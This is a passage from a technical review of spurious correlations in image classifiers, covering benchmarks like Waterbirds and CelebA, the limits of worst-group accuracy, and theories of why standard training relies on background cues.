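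The lowest score, 15.0%, reflects object size as well as background reliance. Shrinking a centred object from the largest size to the smallest lowered accuracy by 20 points even on its own background. A smaller object shows less detail and leaves more of the background exposed, so size changes the evidence from both the object and the background. The rectangles also include a rim of the original background, which may help the classifier. Fatima and colleagues tried automatic outlines instead, but accuracy was lower, mainly because the outlines of small and thin objects such as insects were inaccurate.

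The small objects remain recognisable. A pretrained ResNet-50 scored 16.5% on the "hard" groups, which have random backgrounds and one of the two smaller object sizes. It scored 57.6% after fine-tuning with standard training on 400 of these composite images per class, only 40 of them from the hard groups. Much of the original failure must therefore have come from how the network used the images rather than from missing information.

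A second version uses backgrounds that are especially informative about another class. The researchers took scenes from ten classes that ConvNeXt-Base could often identify with the object removed, such as volleyball, gondola and snorkel, and placed nine dog breeds and a box turtle in front of them. For the largest centred objects, accuracy was 83.2% on their own backgrounds and 45.4% on the new ones. Accuracy on the new backgrounds fell to 17.0% when the objects were in the corner. The researchers chose these backgrounds partly using ConvNeXt-Base's results, which creates the same kind of selection bias as in CounterAnimal, but the other four networks also did worse on them than on random backgrounds.

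### Control and realism

| Approach | What the experimenter controls | How realistic the images are | What can still differ between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pasted photographs (Waterbirds, UrbanCars) | The object, the spurious cues and the strength of each correlation | Low, with cut edges and mismatched light and scale | Colour, brightness and texture of the backgrounds, and how well the object fits the scene |
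| Photographs sorted using a model (CounterAnimal) | Which backgrounds to compare | High, with no editing | The animal's pose, coat and distance, and the quality of the photograph |
| Photographs organised by context (MetaShift, NICO++) | Which contexts to use for training and testing | High, with no editing | Anything else that goes with the context |
| Resampled photographs (the COCO pairs) | The strength of the correlation | High, with no editing | Other objects, the setting and the lighting |
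| Generated images (Spawrious, ImageNet-D) | The requested object and background | Fairly high, though synthetic | How accurately the generator draws the object in each setting |
| Recomposed photographs (Hard-Spurious-ImageNet) | The background, and the object's size and position | Low, with visible rectangles | The object's visible detail, the amount of exposed background and traces left by inpainting |

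Pasting an object onto a new background changes the background and keeps the object, which makes it easier to find out why a classifier fails than it is with natural photographs. But such images are unlikely to come up outside experiments, so natural photographs are better for finding out whether a classifier will fail in use.

*Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) builds two-class tasks from CounterAnimal to get both advantages. One task is to distinguish ptarmigans, whose easy background is snow and hard background is grass, from prairie chickens, for which the two are reversed. During training, each bird appears on only one type of background. The test set contains photographs with the opposite pairings and some held-out photographs with the training pairings. This is close to Waterbirds, but with unedited photographs and a 100% correlation between bird and background in training.

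As the paper says, a classifier that used only the background would fail on the opposite pairings, but a classifier could also fail on them for other reasons. Ptarmigans are white in winter and mostly brown in summer, so if a network is trained on ptarmigans in snow, its training images may include few brown ones. If it then mistakes a brown ptarmigan on grass for a prairie chicken, the cause could be the grass or the bird's feathers.

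## What does worst-group accuracy measure, and what does it show about the cue?

Researchers rank classifiers on Waterbirds, CelebA and most of their successors by worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy a classifier can have if only the proportions of the groups change. It does not identify the cue behind the errors. To find the cue, researchers need at least the accuracy on every group and, for some questions, the classifier's predictions on individual images.

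### The worst mixture of groups

Suppose a test set takes a share $q_g$ of its images from each group $g$, with the shares adding up to 1. The classifier's accuracy on that test set is

$$\text{accuracy}(q) = \sum_{g \in \mathcal{G}} q_g \, \text{accuracy}_g.$$

A weighted average can't be lower than the smallest number in it, and it equals that number when all the weight is on the worst group. Therefore

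$$\min_{q} \sum_{g \in \mathcal{G}} q_g \, \text{accuracy}_g = \min_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \text{accuracy}_g.$$

Sagawa and colleagues make the same argument for the loss. They want a classifier that does well on any mixture of the groups, and the mixture with the highest loss always consists of a single group.

Liu and colleagues' Waterbirds classifier, for example, scores 97.3% when the four groups appear in their training proportions and 85.4% when they appear equally often. It would score 72.6% if every test image showed a waterbird on land, which is the lowest score any mixture of the groups could give.

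Worst-group accuracy is a cautious standard, since few developers expect a test set to contain only one group, such as blond men. Wei, Narasimhan and colleagues (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts*, therefore measured the worst accuracy over group mixtures within a limited distance of a target mixture. This equals accuracy on the target mixture when the limit is zero, and worst-group accuracy when there is no limit. The table gives their results for standard training, averaged over five runs, with equal group proportions as the target.

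| Mixture of groups | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Training proportions | 98.1% | 95.3% |
| Equal proportions | 88.1% | 81.2% |
| Worst within a distance of 0.05 | 84.3% | 73.8% |
| Worst within a distance of 0.2 | 80.5% | 66.0% |
| Worst within a distance of 0.5 | 76.7% | 57.8% |
| Worst of all mixtures | 70.7% | 44.9% |

The same CelebA networks score from 45% to 95% depending on the mixture. A developer who knows roughly which mixture to expect can use one of the middle rows.

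The guarantee covers only changes in the proportions of the groups, because each group's accuracy is itself an average. For example, a classifier might correctly label 80% of the gulls on land but none of the mallards on land. If nine-tenths of the waterbirds on land were gulls and the rest were mallards, its accuracy on the group would be 72%, but its accuracy on a test set of only those mallards would be zero.

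*Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) tests this by changing the mix of species within the minority group of Waterbirds. Worst-group accuracy fell notably for most of the existing methods it compared. One of them, PDE, did slightly better than the paper's own method on the original images, but its score fell by about 34.7% on the new mix. The guarantee also doesn't cover backgrounds missing from the test set, such as lawns or car parks.

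### The reweighted average

For Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues report an average accuracy that weights each group's test accuracy by the group's share of the training set. It therefore estimates accuracy on images with the same mix of groups as the training set, although the test set is evenly split.

With these weights, the smallest group has almost no effect on the average. If Liu and colleagues' classifier had misclassified every waterbird on land, its weighted average accuracy would have fallen only from 97.3% to 96.5%.

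*Inference Dynamics* (2026), which studies how classifiers keep using cues after the cues are removed from an image, defines average accuracy without these weights, as the share of correct answers over all evaluation examples. The choice of average can change the gap between average and worst-group accuracy. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) treats a small gap, together with high worst-group accuracy, as a sign of robustness. For Liu and colleagues' classifier, the gap is 25 points with the weighted average and 13 points with the unweighted one.

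### How precise is the number?

The worst group is often also the smallest, which makes its accuracy the least precise figure in a table of results. For an accuracy $p$ measured on $n$ independent images, the standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

For the 180 blond men in CelebA's test set, an accuracy of 45% has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.45 \times 0.55}{180}} \approx 0.037,$$

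or 3.7 points. Two standard errors either side of 45% give a range from about 38% to 52%. Sagawa and colleagues print such errors beside some of their results. One of their standard-training networks has a worst-group accuracy of 47.8% on CelebA with an error of 3.7 points, while its average of 94.9% has an error of only 0.2.

Retraining the network adds more variation. Worst-group accuracy had a standard deviation of 5.3 points across Wei and colleagues' five CelebA networks, even though all five were tested on the same 180 photographs. A repeat with new photographs and a new training run could easily differ from a single network's result by 5 or 6 points.

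Taking the minimum also biases the result downwards. Suppose a classifier's true accuracy is 80% on each of four groups, and the test set has 180 images of each. Its measured accuracy will vary between groups by chance, so the expected worst-group accuracy is about 77%. With 12 such groups, it would be about 75%.

*De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) showed that common measures of how much a model's performance varies between groups, including the gap between the best and worst groups, are biased upward. Sampling error makes the groups look more unequal than they are, especially when some groups are small. Bootstrapping, the usual way of estimating uncertainty by resampling the test data many times, does not solve the problem, because its intervals miss the true value far too often. On a dataset of people's incomes, the ordinary measures showed statistically significant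 differences between groups, but the paper's corrected measure did not.

For standard training on CelebA, the downward bias hardly matters. Liu and colleagues' classifier scores 42 points lower on blond men than on any other group, so chance could not plausibly change which group is worst. The bias is larger when accuracy is nearly equal across groups, which is the aim of methods such as group DRO. It may therefore lower a successful method's score by about a point more than a poor method's.

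In the version of ImageNet-9 that Bell and colleagues tested, a standard network's accuracy varied little across groups, with a standard deviation of only 0.65 points. They conclude that this benchmark does not produce a "worst group". Chance probably largely determines which group has the lowest score.

### Choosing a model with group labels

Worst-group accuracy often determines which network researchers report as well as how they score it. Each combination of learning rate, penalty and stopping time gives a different candidate, and the candidates can differ greatly even when all of them use standard training. These are Sagawa and colleagues' results on Waterbirds:

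| Standard training with | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One pass through the training images | 93.8% | 6.7% |
| A strong penalty on large weights | 95.7% | 21.3% |
| Usual settings, trained to convergence | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| Settings and stopping time chosen by worst-group validation accuracy | 97.0% | 63.7% |

The average accuracies differ by less than 4 points, while the worst-group accuracies differ by 57 points. On Waterbirds, choosing the network with the highest average accuracy would have made little difference, because that network is also nearly the best on the worst group. On CelebA, the network with the highest average accuracy (95.8%) has a worst-group accuracy of 37.8%, ten points lower than that of the network chosen by worst-group validation accuracy.

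Sagawa and colleagues, Bell and colleagues, and the paper on hierarchical ambiguity sets all use worst-group validation accuracy to choose models. Calculating it requires the label and the spurious cue for every validation image, of which there are 1,199 in Waterbirds and 19,867 in CelebA. A method that trains without group labels can therefore still need them to choose its settings. Researchers who use these labels also have to know in advance what the spurious cue is.

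*Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) sorts methods by where they need group labels. Group DRO needs them in training, while Just Train Twice and last-layer retraining need them only in validation. The paper lists standard training among the methods that need none, but this depends on how researchers tune it. Wei and colleagues list standard training as using group labels in validation, and Sagawa and colleagues used them for the last row above. Two papers can therefore report different baselines for standard training if only one used group labels to tune it.

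Validation scores also have sampling error. CelebA's validation set has 182 blond men, so the standard error at 45% accuracy is again 3.7 points, and a search over many candidates will tend to favour those that scored well by chance. This inflates the selected candidate's validation score, so the reported score has to come from separate test images.

Where no group labels exist, *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* instead uses worst-class accuracy, the classifier's lowest accuracy on any class. This needs only class labels, but it can be much higher than worst-group accuracy. Liu and colleagues' CelebA classifier is right for 86% of blond people, its worst class, but only 47% of blond men.

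### From group accuracies to answers

A group's accuracy depends on both what the classifier answers and which answer is correct for that group. A classifier that answers "waterbird" more often will be more accurate on waterbirds and less accurate on landbirds. Converting each group's accuracy to the rate at which the classifier answers "waterbird" makes it easier to see what drives the answers. This rate equals the accuracy for waterbirds and, if the classifier can give only two answers, 100% minus the accuracy for landbirds.

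Ranasinghe, McKinzie and colleagues (2022), in *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models*, tested OpenAI's CLIP on Waterbirds without any training on the dataset. It classified 88.3% of waterbirds correctly on water and 70.1% on land. For landbirds, the figures were 90.5% on water and 99.1% on land. The rates of answering "waterbird" are therefore:

| | On water | On land | Effect of the background |
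|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.3% | 70.1% | 18.2 |
| Landbirds | 9.5% | 0.9% | 8.6 |
| Effect of the bird | 78.8 | 69.2 | |

Each row of the table has one kind of bird, and each column has one background. The mean effect of changing the bird is (78.8 + 69.2) / 2 = 74.0 points, and the mean effect of changing the background is (18.2 + 8.6) / 2 = 13.4 points. An ideal classifier that used only the bird would have effects of 100 and 0, and one that used only the background would have effects of 0 and 100. This CLIP model used the background, but the bird had more than five times as much influence on its answers.

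The classifier's worst-group accuracy was 70.1%, meaning that it misclassified 29.9% of waterbirds on land. It also misclassified 11.7% of waterbirds on water, where the background should have helped. Only the remaining 18 points of error are associated with the change of background, which worst-group accuracy alone would not show.

The background matters more for waterbirds when measured in percentage points, but more for landbirds when measured in odds. A water background raises the rate of "waterbird" answers by 18.2 points for waterbirds and 8.6 for landbirds, though the rate for landbirds on land is already close to zero and could not be much lower. It multiplies the odds (the chance of answering "waterbird" divided by the chance of answering "landbird") by about 3 for waterbirds and about 12 for landbirds.

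Ranasinghe and colleagues compared each part of the image with text descriptions of waterbirds, landbirds and background, dropped the parts that best matched "background", and used the rest to choose between the two kinds of bird. This differs from CLIP's ordinary zero-shot procedure, and they report that results vary substantially with the wording of the descriptions. The figures therefore apply to one early model with one set of prompts. More recent vision-language models still rely on backgrounds, judging by the gaps of 11 to 12 points on ImageNet-9 in 2026.

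The same paper reports group accuracies for two models that the researchers trained on 12 million captioned images. One is their own version of CLIP, and the other, CLIPpy, is a version modified to capture where objects are in the picture. The next table compares all three with Liu and colleagues' ResNet-50, which had standard training on Waterbirds.

| Classifier | Worst-group accuracy | Mean effect of the bird | Mean effect of the background |
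|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CLIP | 70.1% | 74.0 | 13.4 |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 72.6% | 70.8 | 24.9 |
| CLIPpy | 74.9% | 58.0 | 3.1 |
| CLIP trained on 12 million images | 38.8% | 19.4 | 32.5 |

The first three classifiers have worst-group accuracies within 5 points of each other, but the background effect is eight times as large for the ResNet-50 as for CLIPpy. CLIPpy is the weakest of the three at telling the birds apart, and misclassifies about a quarter of waterbirds on either background. For the classifier in the last row, the background influences predictions more than the bird does.

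Some papers report only average and worst-group accuracy. On Waterbirds, these two numbers can be enough to show a background effect. Sagawa and colleagues' converged network has a weighted average accuracy of 97.3% and a worst-group accuracy of 60.0%, so its weighted errors total 2.7 points. The worst group must be waterbirds on land or landbirds on water, because a 40% error rate on either of the other two, much larger groups would have pulled the average well below 97.3%. If the worst group was waterbirds on land, it accounts for about 0.5 of the 2.7 points, leaving 2.2 for the other three groups. Waterbirds on water carry 22% of the weight, so the network misclassified at most about 10% of them. Its accuracy was therefore at least 90% for waterbirds on water and 60% for those on land, a difference of at least 30 points. If the worst group was landbirds on water, the same reasoning gives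 a difference of at least 38 points between landbirds on land and those on water.

### The same score from different causes

Three invented classifiers show how little the worst-group accuracy alone narrows down the cause. Each has a score of 60%:

| Cause of the errors | Waterbirds on water | Waterbirds on land | Landbirds on water | Landbirds on land | Effect of the bird | Effect of the background |
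|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partly follows the background | 100% | 60% | 60% | 100% | 60 | 40 |
| Leans towards "landbird" | 60% | 60% | 100% | 100% | 60 | 0 |
| Cannot recognise some waterbirds | 60% | 60% | 100% | 100% | 60 | 0 |

The effect of the background distinguishes the first classifier from the other two, which have identical group accuracies. To tell those two apart, a researcher can vary the threshold for answering "waterbird". If the second classifier ranks nearly all waterbirds above nearly all landbirds but its threshold is too high, lowering the threshold will fix most of the errors. The third classifier can't distinguish some waterbirds from landbirds, so lowering its threshold enough to catch them will also produce errors on landbirds.

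Wei and colleagues did something similar with real networks. They left the network unchanged and multiplied its score for one of the two classes by a constant, which they chose using group labels from the validation set. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose from 44.9% to 79.4%, while the average on the training mixture fell from 95.3% to 90.7%. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose only from 70.7% to 77.1%. Much of the poor score on CelebA therefore comes from how readily the network predicts "blond", which a single constant can largely correct.

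The answers still vary with gender. In Liu and colleagues' results, the odds of the answer "blond" are about 9 times as high for blond women as for blond men, and about 7 times as high for dark-haired women as for dark-haired men. But because the threshold for "blond" is high, this difference lowers accuracy for blond men far more than it would at a lower threshold.

*Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) analyses a simplified model in which the spurious cue always matches the label in training. In this model, worst-group error depends on how strongly the classifier responds to the spurious cue and how strongly it responds to the intended cue. A method could therefore improve its score by reducing the first response or increasing the second. If the classifier has learned to use the spurious cue in reverse, the worst groups are the ones it saw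 in training, where the cues agree.

Bell and colleagues tried to separate the difficulty caused by the spurious cue from other kinds of difficulty. They trained one network in the standard way and another with weights that give small groups more influence. Then they compared the probabilities that the two networks assign to the correct labels in the worst group:

$$K = \log \frac{P(\text{correct labels in the worst group} \mid \text{reweighted network})}{P(\text{correct labels in the worst group} \mid \text{standard network})}.$$

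*K* is high if reweighting makes the correct labels much more likely, which the researchers take as a sign that the spurious cue is a main source of difficulty. *K* is 2.39 for CelebA and 1.32 for Waterbirds, but −0.47 for NICO++, which has photographs of every category in the same contexts. Yet worst-group accuracy is about 38% on NICO++ and about 78% on Waterbirds. Worst-group accuracy can therefore be very low even when the spurious cue is not the main problem.

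In altered versions of Waterbirds, *K* rose as the correlation became stronger and fell as the researchers added noise to the backgrounds. But *K* does not separate all three of the invented causes. Giving equal weight to the four CelebA groups raises the share of blond people from 15% to 50%, which makes the network more likely to answer "blond". Part of CelebA's high *K* may therefore come from correcting the network's bias towards "not blond" rather than from reducing its use of gender.

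### What do group averages leave open?

The accuracies on all four groups together do not show how often the background changes the answer for a particular bird. Each bird in the Waterbirds test set appears on only one background, so the waterbirds on water and those on land are different birds. If a researcher pasted every waterbird onto both kinds of background, the drop in CLIP's accuracy from water to land would equal the share of birds it got right only on water minus the share it got right only on land. Many pairs of shares could produce an average difference of 18.2 points.

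If moving the waterbirds from water to land only turned CLIP's correct answers into wrong ones, its answer would change for 18.2% of them. If every bird it got wrong on water were right on land, the figure would be 41.6%. The range is wider for CLIPpy. Its accuracy on waterbirds differs by only 2 points between backgrounds, but its answer could change for anywhere from 2% to 48% of the birds, because changes in opposite directions cancel out in the average. A small accuracy gap between backgrounds therefore does not prove that the background rarely matters. Testing the same object on several backgrounds, as the image-by-image sorting on ImageNet-9 does, directly measures how often the answer changes.

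Group accuracies also average over every unlabelled feature. UrbanCars shows how much this can matter because it has labels for two spurious cues, the background and an object beside the car. The standard ResNet-50 was about 82% accurate when only the background was mismatched and about 28% accurate when both were. If the researchers had labelled only the background, accuracy on images with a mismatched background would have been about 80% in a test set where the object matched the car 95% of the time, and about 55% in one where it matched half the time. Even with the same network, cars and backgrounds, the unlabelled object would have caused a 25-point difference.

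*Inference Dynamics* addresses part of this problem on UrbanCars. Alongside worst-group accuracy, it reports accuracy on images in which the cues match the label, which shows whether a correction has made previously right answers wrong. It also reports results for each cue separately, averaged over the other. But those results still depend on how often the other cue matches the label, and researchers can average over a cue only if they have labelled it.

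An unlabelled cue can also raise the scores. If waterbirds filled more of the picture than landbirds, a classifier could use size to do well in all four Waterbirds groups, since changing only the background leaves each bird's size the same. The calculation above would treat this as an effect of the bird, because it includes everything that comes with the cut-out, whether or not a person would use it to recognise a waterbird.

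## Why does standard training produce classifiers that follow the spurious cue?

In Waterbirds, unlike in Colored MNIST, a classifier that used the intended cue perfectly would gain nothing from the spurious one. It is therefore puzzling that networks with standard training still follow the habitat for many of the birds shown on the wrong background.

### What a network learns early and late

One clue is how well a network fits the worst group at different stages of training. Sagawa and colleagues trained networks to minimise the average loss. They stopped one early, trained another to convergence, and trained a third with a much stronger penalty on large weights (10,000 times the usual strength on Waterbirds and 1,000 times on CelebA).

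| Dataset | Standard training | Worst group, training images | Worst group, test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Stopped early | 7.1% | 6.7% |
| Waterbirds | Strong penalty on large weights | 35.7% | 21.3% |
| Waterbirds | Converged | 100.0% | 60.0% |
| CelebA | Stopped early | 14.2% | 25.0% |
| CelebA | Strong penalty on large weights | 40.4% | 37.8% |
| CelebA | Converged | 99.9% | 41.1% |

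The Waterbirds network whose training was stopped early classified birds almost entirely by habitat. Its weighted average test accuracy was 93.8%, which leaves 6.2 percentage points of error. If its worst group was waterbirds on land, that group accounts for 1.1 of those points. Even if every other error was a waterbird on water, a group that carries 22% of the weight, the network classified at least 77% of those birds correctly, compared with 6.7% of waterbirds on land.

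The average loss helps explain why the network learns the habitat first. Early in training, responding to the habitat lowers the loss on 95% of the images. Once the network fits those images, they contribute little, and most of the remaining loss comes from the exceptions. The network can then reduce the loss by learning more about birds or by memorising details of the photographs it still gets wrong.

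Memorisation, a common explanation for how a network fits the training images that contradict the spurious cue, is only partly right on Waterbirds. The memorised details of one photograph don't help with another, so memorisation alone would have left test accuracy on such images near 7%. It rose to 60%, so the network also learned something about birds that carries over to new images. The 40-point gap between training and test accuracy is consistent with memorisation.

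The evidence for memorisation is stronger on CelebA. The network with the strong penalty fitted 40% of the worst training group, and the converged network fitted nearly all of it. The converged network's accuracy on this group was therefore about 60 points higher in training, but only 3 points higher at test, which is less than the standard error for the 180 blond men in the test set. The penalty may have had other effects, so this comparison doesn't completely isolate memorisation.

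When Sagawa and colleagues used group DRO on Waterbirds and again stopped early, worst-group test accuracy was 86.0%. The same kind of pretrained network can therefore learn to classify mismatched birds in a short run when training minimises the loss of the worst-performing group, so these snapshots don't show that birds are slow to learn. Preventing memorisation is also not enough to stop a network from following the spurious cue. With the strong penalty, the network could no longer fit every image, and the average loss was lowest when it sacrificed accuracy on the rare group.

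### Memorising the exceptions

A network that can memorise images can reach 100% training accuracy either by using the bird, or by using the habitat and memorising the images where the two don't match. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) studied how a model's size affects which solution it learns. A model is *overparameterised* when it has many more adjustable weights than it needs to fit all its training examples.

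They used a reweighted loss that counts all four groups equally, however many images each has. On CelebA, they trained ResNet-10 networks of different widths. On Waterbirds, they took features from a fixed, pretrained ResNet-18, combined them at random into between 1 and 10,000 new features, and trained a linear classifier on those.

| Dataset | Worst-group test accuracy, best small model | Worst-group test accuracy, models that fit all training images |
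|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 74.4% | Below 40% for the larger networks |
| Waterbirds | 73.4% | 57.6% at best |

Increasing model size raised average accuracy on both datasets. It also lowered worst-group accuracy, but only with the reweighted loss. With standard training, worst-group accuracy was poor at every model size.

The proposed explanation is that training tends to find solutions with small weights, and that memorising an image requires larger weights. This tendency is a hypothesis for deep networks but has been proved for linear classifiers. If a linear classifier can fit all its training data, gradient descent, the usual step-by-step way of lowering the loss, gradually approaches the solution that separates the classes with the smallest sum of squared weights.

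A simplified version of the paper's model has 100 training images. The habitat points to the right label in 95 of them and the wrong label in 5. The bird cue is noisier, perhaps because some birds are blurred, and points to the right label in 80 images and the wrong one in the other 20. A cue adds its weight to an image's score if it points to the right label and subtracts it otherwise. Every image also has a unique detail, whose weight changes only that image's score. The classifier must give every training image a score of at least 1.

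With a weight of 1 on the habitat, 95 images reach the required score and 5 have a score of −1. Each of those 5 needs a weight of 2 on its private detail. With a weight of 1 on the bird instead, 20 images need the same correction. The sums of squared weights are

$$\text{habitat: } 1^2 + 5 \times 2^2 = 21, \qquad \text{bird: } 1^2 + 20 \times 2^2 = 81.$$

The habitat solution needs much smaller weights overall. A mixture of the two cues lowers the total slightly further, to about 18, but gives the habitat nearly five times the weight of the bird. New images have new private details, so on those images the mixed classifier follows the habitat whenever the two cues disagree. It therefore misclassifies every new image from the minority groups, even though it fits every training image.

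The example also shows why reweighting stops working in large models. A large model has to fit every image, whatever its weight, so the group weights don't appear in the two sums. A small model without private details can't fit the exceptions, so it uses the cue that is right for more of the weighted images. With standard training, that cue is the habitat, which is right for 95%. If the four groups count equally, the habitat is right for only 50% and the bird for 80%, so the small model uses the bird.

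Discarding images changes the calculation in a way that reweighting doesn't. If only 5 of the 95 matching images remain, relying on the habitat still leaves 5 exceptions and a penalty of 21. Relying on the bird now leaves about 2 exceptions among 10 images, and its penalty falls to 9. Experiments match this prediction. When Sagawa and colleagues trained a large network on equally sized CelebA groups, using only 3.4% of the images, its worst-group accuracy was 84.9%.

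In their simulations with reweighting, extra parameters lowered worst-group accuracy only if the majority groups were large enough and the spurious cue was sufficiently informative compared with the intended one. With 3,000 training examples, 90% of them in the majority groups, worst-group accuracy fell from 71.5% for the best small model to about 45% for very large ones. With equal groups, larger models did better than small ones. Their theorem assumes at least 2,000 majority examples for every minority example, far more than the 19 to 1 in Waterbirds. The proof needs that ratio, but the harm can begin at lower ones, as the simulations show. Under the theorem, worst-group accuracy is at most one third for a sufficiently large model and more than three quarters for a small one in a comparable setting.

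A more serious limitation is that the intended cue is noisy. In the main simulation, the best rule using only the intended cue would be right about 84% of the time, while the spurious cue matched the label in 90% of the training examples. This makes the simulation more like Colored MNIST than Waterbirds. It still applies to Waterbirds if the network's features capture the bird imperfectly, because the habitat then adds useful information. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a trade-off of this kind for standard training. In its model, some reliance on the spurious cue can lower the test loss if the test data resemble the training data.

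### When the intended cue is always right

It is harder to explain why a network follows the spurious cue when it can identify the bird perfectly from the bird's own features. In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) chose to study tasks in which the intended cue is always right and easy to use, and the spurious cue is sometimes wrong.

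In the simplest case, each cue is either +1 or −1. Let *b* be the weight on the bird and *h* the weight on the habitat. Every matching image scores *b* + *h*, and every mismatched one scores *b* − *h*. The smallest weights that bring both scores to at least 1 are *b* = 1 and *h* = 0. A preference for small weights therefore produces a classifier that ignores the habitat, even if 99% of the images match. Nagarajan and colleagues identify two properties of real training data that change this result.

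#### Geometric skew

Some real birds are harder to recognise than others. Nagarajan and colleagues found that linear classifiers needed larger weights to separate the classes as the number of training images grew, both on handwritten digits and on the small photographs in CIFAR-10. They suspect, but don't prove, that larger samples contain more of the rare, difficult images. Waterbirds has 4,555 matching training images and only 240 mismatched ones, so the hardest birds are probably on matching backgrounds.

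Suppose the bird cue has a strength of only 0.25 in the hardest matching image and 1 in the hardest mismatched image. A bird-only classifier needs a weight of 4 to bring the score of the hardest image to 1, and its squared weight is 16. If the classifier may also use the habitat, it has to satisfy

$$0.25\,b + h \ge 1 \quad \text{(matching)}, \qquad b - h \ge 1 \quad \text{(mismatched)}.$$

The smallest solution is *b* = 1.6 and *h* = 0.6, with a sum of squares of only 2.92. The habitat provides most of the score for the difficult matching birds, so the weight on the bird only needs to be large enough to classify the easier mismatched birds.

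This classifier also gets every training image right. But on a new mismatched image with a bird cue of 0.25, its score is 1.6 × 0.25 − 0.6 = −0.2, so it misclassifies the image. It still classifies mismatched birds correctly when their cue is stronger than 0.375. This partial failure is closer to the 60% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds than the memorisation example, in which every minority image fails.

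In general, the size of the effect depends on how much less weight the minority images require than the full training set. Write $\|w_{\min}\|$ for the length of the smallest intended-cue solution that fits the minority images, and $\|w_{\text{all}}\|$ for the one that fits all images. If the habitat takes the values +1 and −1, then, in the informal version of the theorem,

$$1 - 2\sqrt{\frac{\|w_{\min}\|}{\|w_{\text{all}}\|}} \;\le\; h \;\le\; \frac{\|w_{\text{all}}\|}{\|w_{\min}\|} - 1.$$

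In the example, the two lengths are 1 and 4, so the bounds are 0 and 3, and *h* = 0.6 lies between them. The lower bound approaches 1 as the correlation approaches 100% and the minority groups shrink, while the upper bound approaches 0 as the groups become equal in size. This agrees with the earlier Waterbirds results, in which worst-group accuracy fell most steeply as the last mismatched birds were removed from the training set.

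#### Statistical skew

The other property is the number of images of each kind. It matters even when all the birds are equally clear, because training stops long before gradient descent reaches the smallest-weight solution. Take the case with two values per cue again, and let *p* be the share of matching images. For a loss that falls exponentially with the score, the average is

$$L(b, h) = p\,e^{-(b+h)} + (1-p)\,e^{-(b-h)}.$$

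If both weights start at zero, the first step increases them in the ratio 1 to 2*p* − 1. With 95% matching images, the habitat therefore gets 90% as much weight as the bird. Later steps correct the imbalance, but very slowly. The weight on the habitat levels off at

$$h = \tfrac{1}{2} \ln \frac{p}{1-p} \approx 1.47,$$

while the weight on the bird continues to grow, but only like the logarithm of the training time. In units that correspond roughly to steps of size 1, the habitat's weight falls to half of the bird's after about 28 units and to a tenth after about 5.7 million. With 60% matching images, it reaches a tenth after about 4 units.

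The classifier labels all four combinations correctly throughout, because *b* is always larger than *h*. It makes errors when the test images differ from the training images. For example, it would mislabel a new bird on the wrong background for the first 28 units if the bird were half as distinct as those in training.

To test whether this effect occurs in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues made two copies of each image, one with a matching spurious cue and one with an opposing cue. They repeated the matching copies until these outnumbered the opposing copies 10 to 1. Repeating an image adds no harder examples, so it can't create a geometric skew. Networks trained on the unbalanced set still relied more on the spurious cue than networks trained on the balanced set. This held for digits with an added colour channel and for CIFAR-10 photographs with a coloured line.

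The theory implies that linear classifiers on these easy tasks won't rely on the spurious cue if neither skew is present. Nagarajan and colleagues don't extend that claim to deep networks on real photographs, where they expect further causes.

### Which cue does a network prefer?

In the linear examples, the bird and the habitat are equally easy to read from the image. But in a photograph, a network has to compute both from pixels, and a large area of blue may be easier to detect than the shape of a bill.

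Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, tested how far a preference for the easier cue can go. They placed a handwritten 0 above each picture of a car and a handwritten 1 above each picture of a truck. Either half was enough to identify the class, and a network trained on the vehicles alone scored 95.4%. But four kinds of network trained on the combined pictures used only the digits. Swapping the vehicles at random had essentially no effect on the networks' outputs, while swapping the digits reduced their accuracy to chance.

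Networks can prefer a simple cue even when it is less reliable than a complex one, as the habitat is in Waterbirds. Shah and colleagues measured a cue's simplicity by the number of straight pieces needed in a boundary between the classes. They trained networks on data with one cue that could separate the classes with 95% accuracy using a single straight boundary, and several cues that were always right but required six pieces. The networks were about 95% accurate on new data, but their accuracy fell to 50% when the researchers scrambled the simple cue. When the training data didn't include the simple cue, the same networks learned the complex ones and reached 100% accuracy.

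These tasks are artificial, built so that the difference in complexity is large and easy to define. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) notes that earlier demonstrations used such data because the field lacked a general definition of a feature. Results on these tasks show that networks can ignore a perfectly predictive cue, but they don't show that a habitat is simpler than a bird in the same sense.

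Scimeca and colleagues found that their networks relied on colour over the other cues when colour, scale, shape and orientation all matched the label. To find out why, they estimated each cue's complexity by training ResNet-20 networks of different widths on one cue at a time and recording the smallest network that made fewer than 1% errors on its training images. Colour required about 1,200 parameters, scale 4,600 and shape 17,600. Even 273,000 were not enough for orientation. This order matches the order in which the ResNet-20 relied on the cues.

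They also took networks that already followed shape, scale or orientation, disturbed the weights, and resumed training on images in which all the cues agreed. With larger disturbances, these networks drifted towards colour. Networks that already followed colour kept doing so even after large disturbances. The researchers conclude that far more weight settings produce a colour classifier, so training is more likely to end at one.

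The cue that is easiest for a classifier to use can be a worse predictor of the label than another cue. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) calls a cue's ease of use its *availability* and how well it predicts the label its *predictivity*, and varies the two separately. In one experiment, the intended cue was right 90% of the time and the spurious cue 85%, but the spurious cue was 64 times as strong in the input. Non-linear networks relied on the spurious cue more than the statistically best classifier would, and the excess grew with the number of layers.

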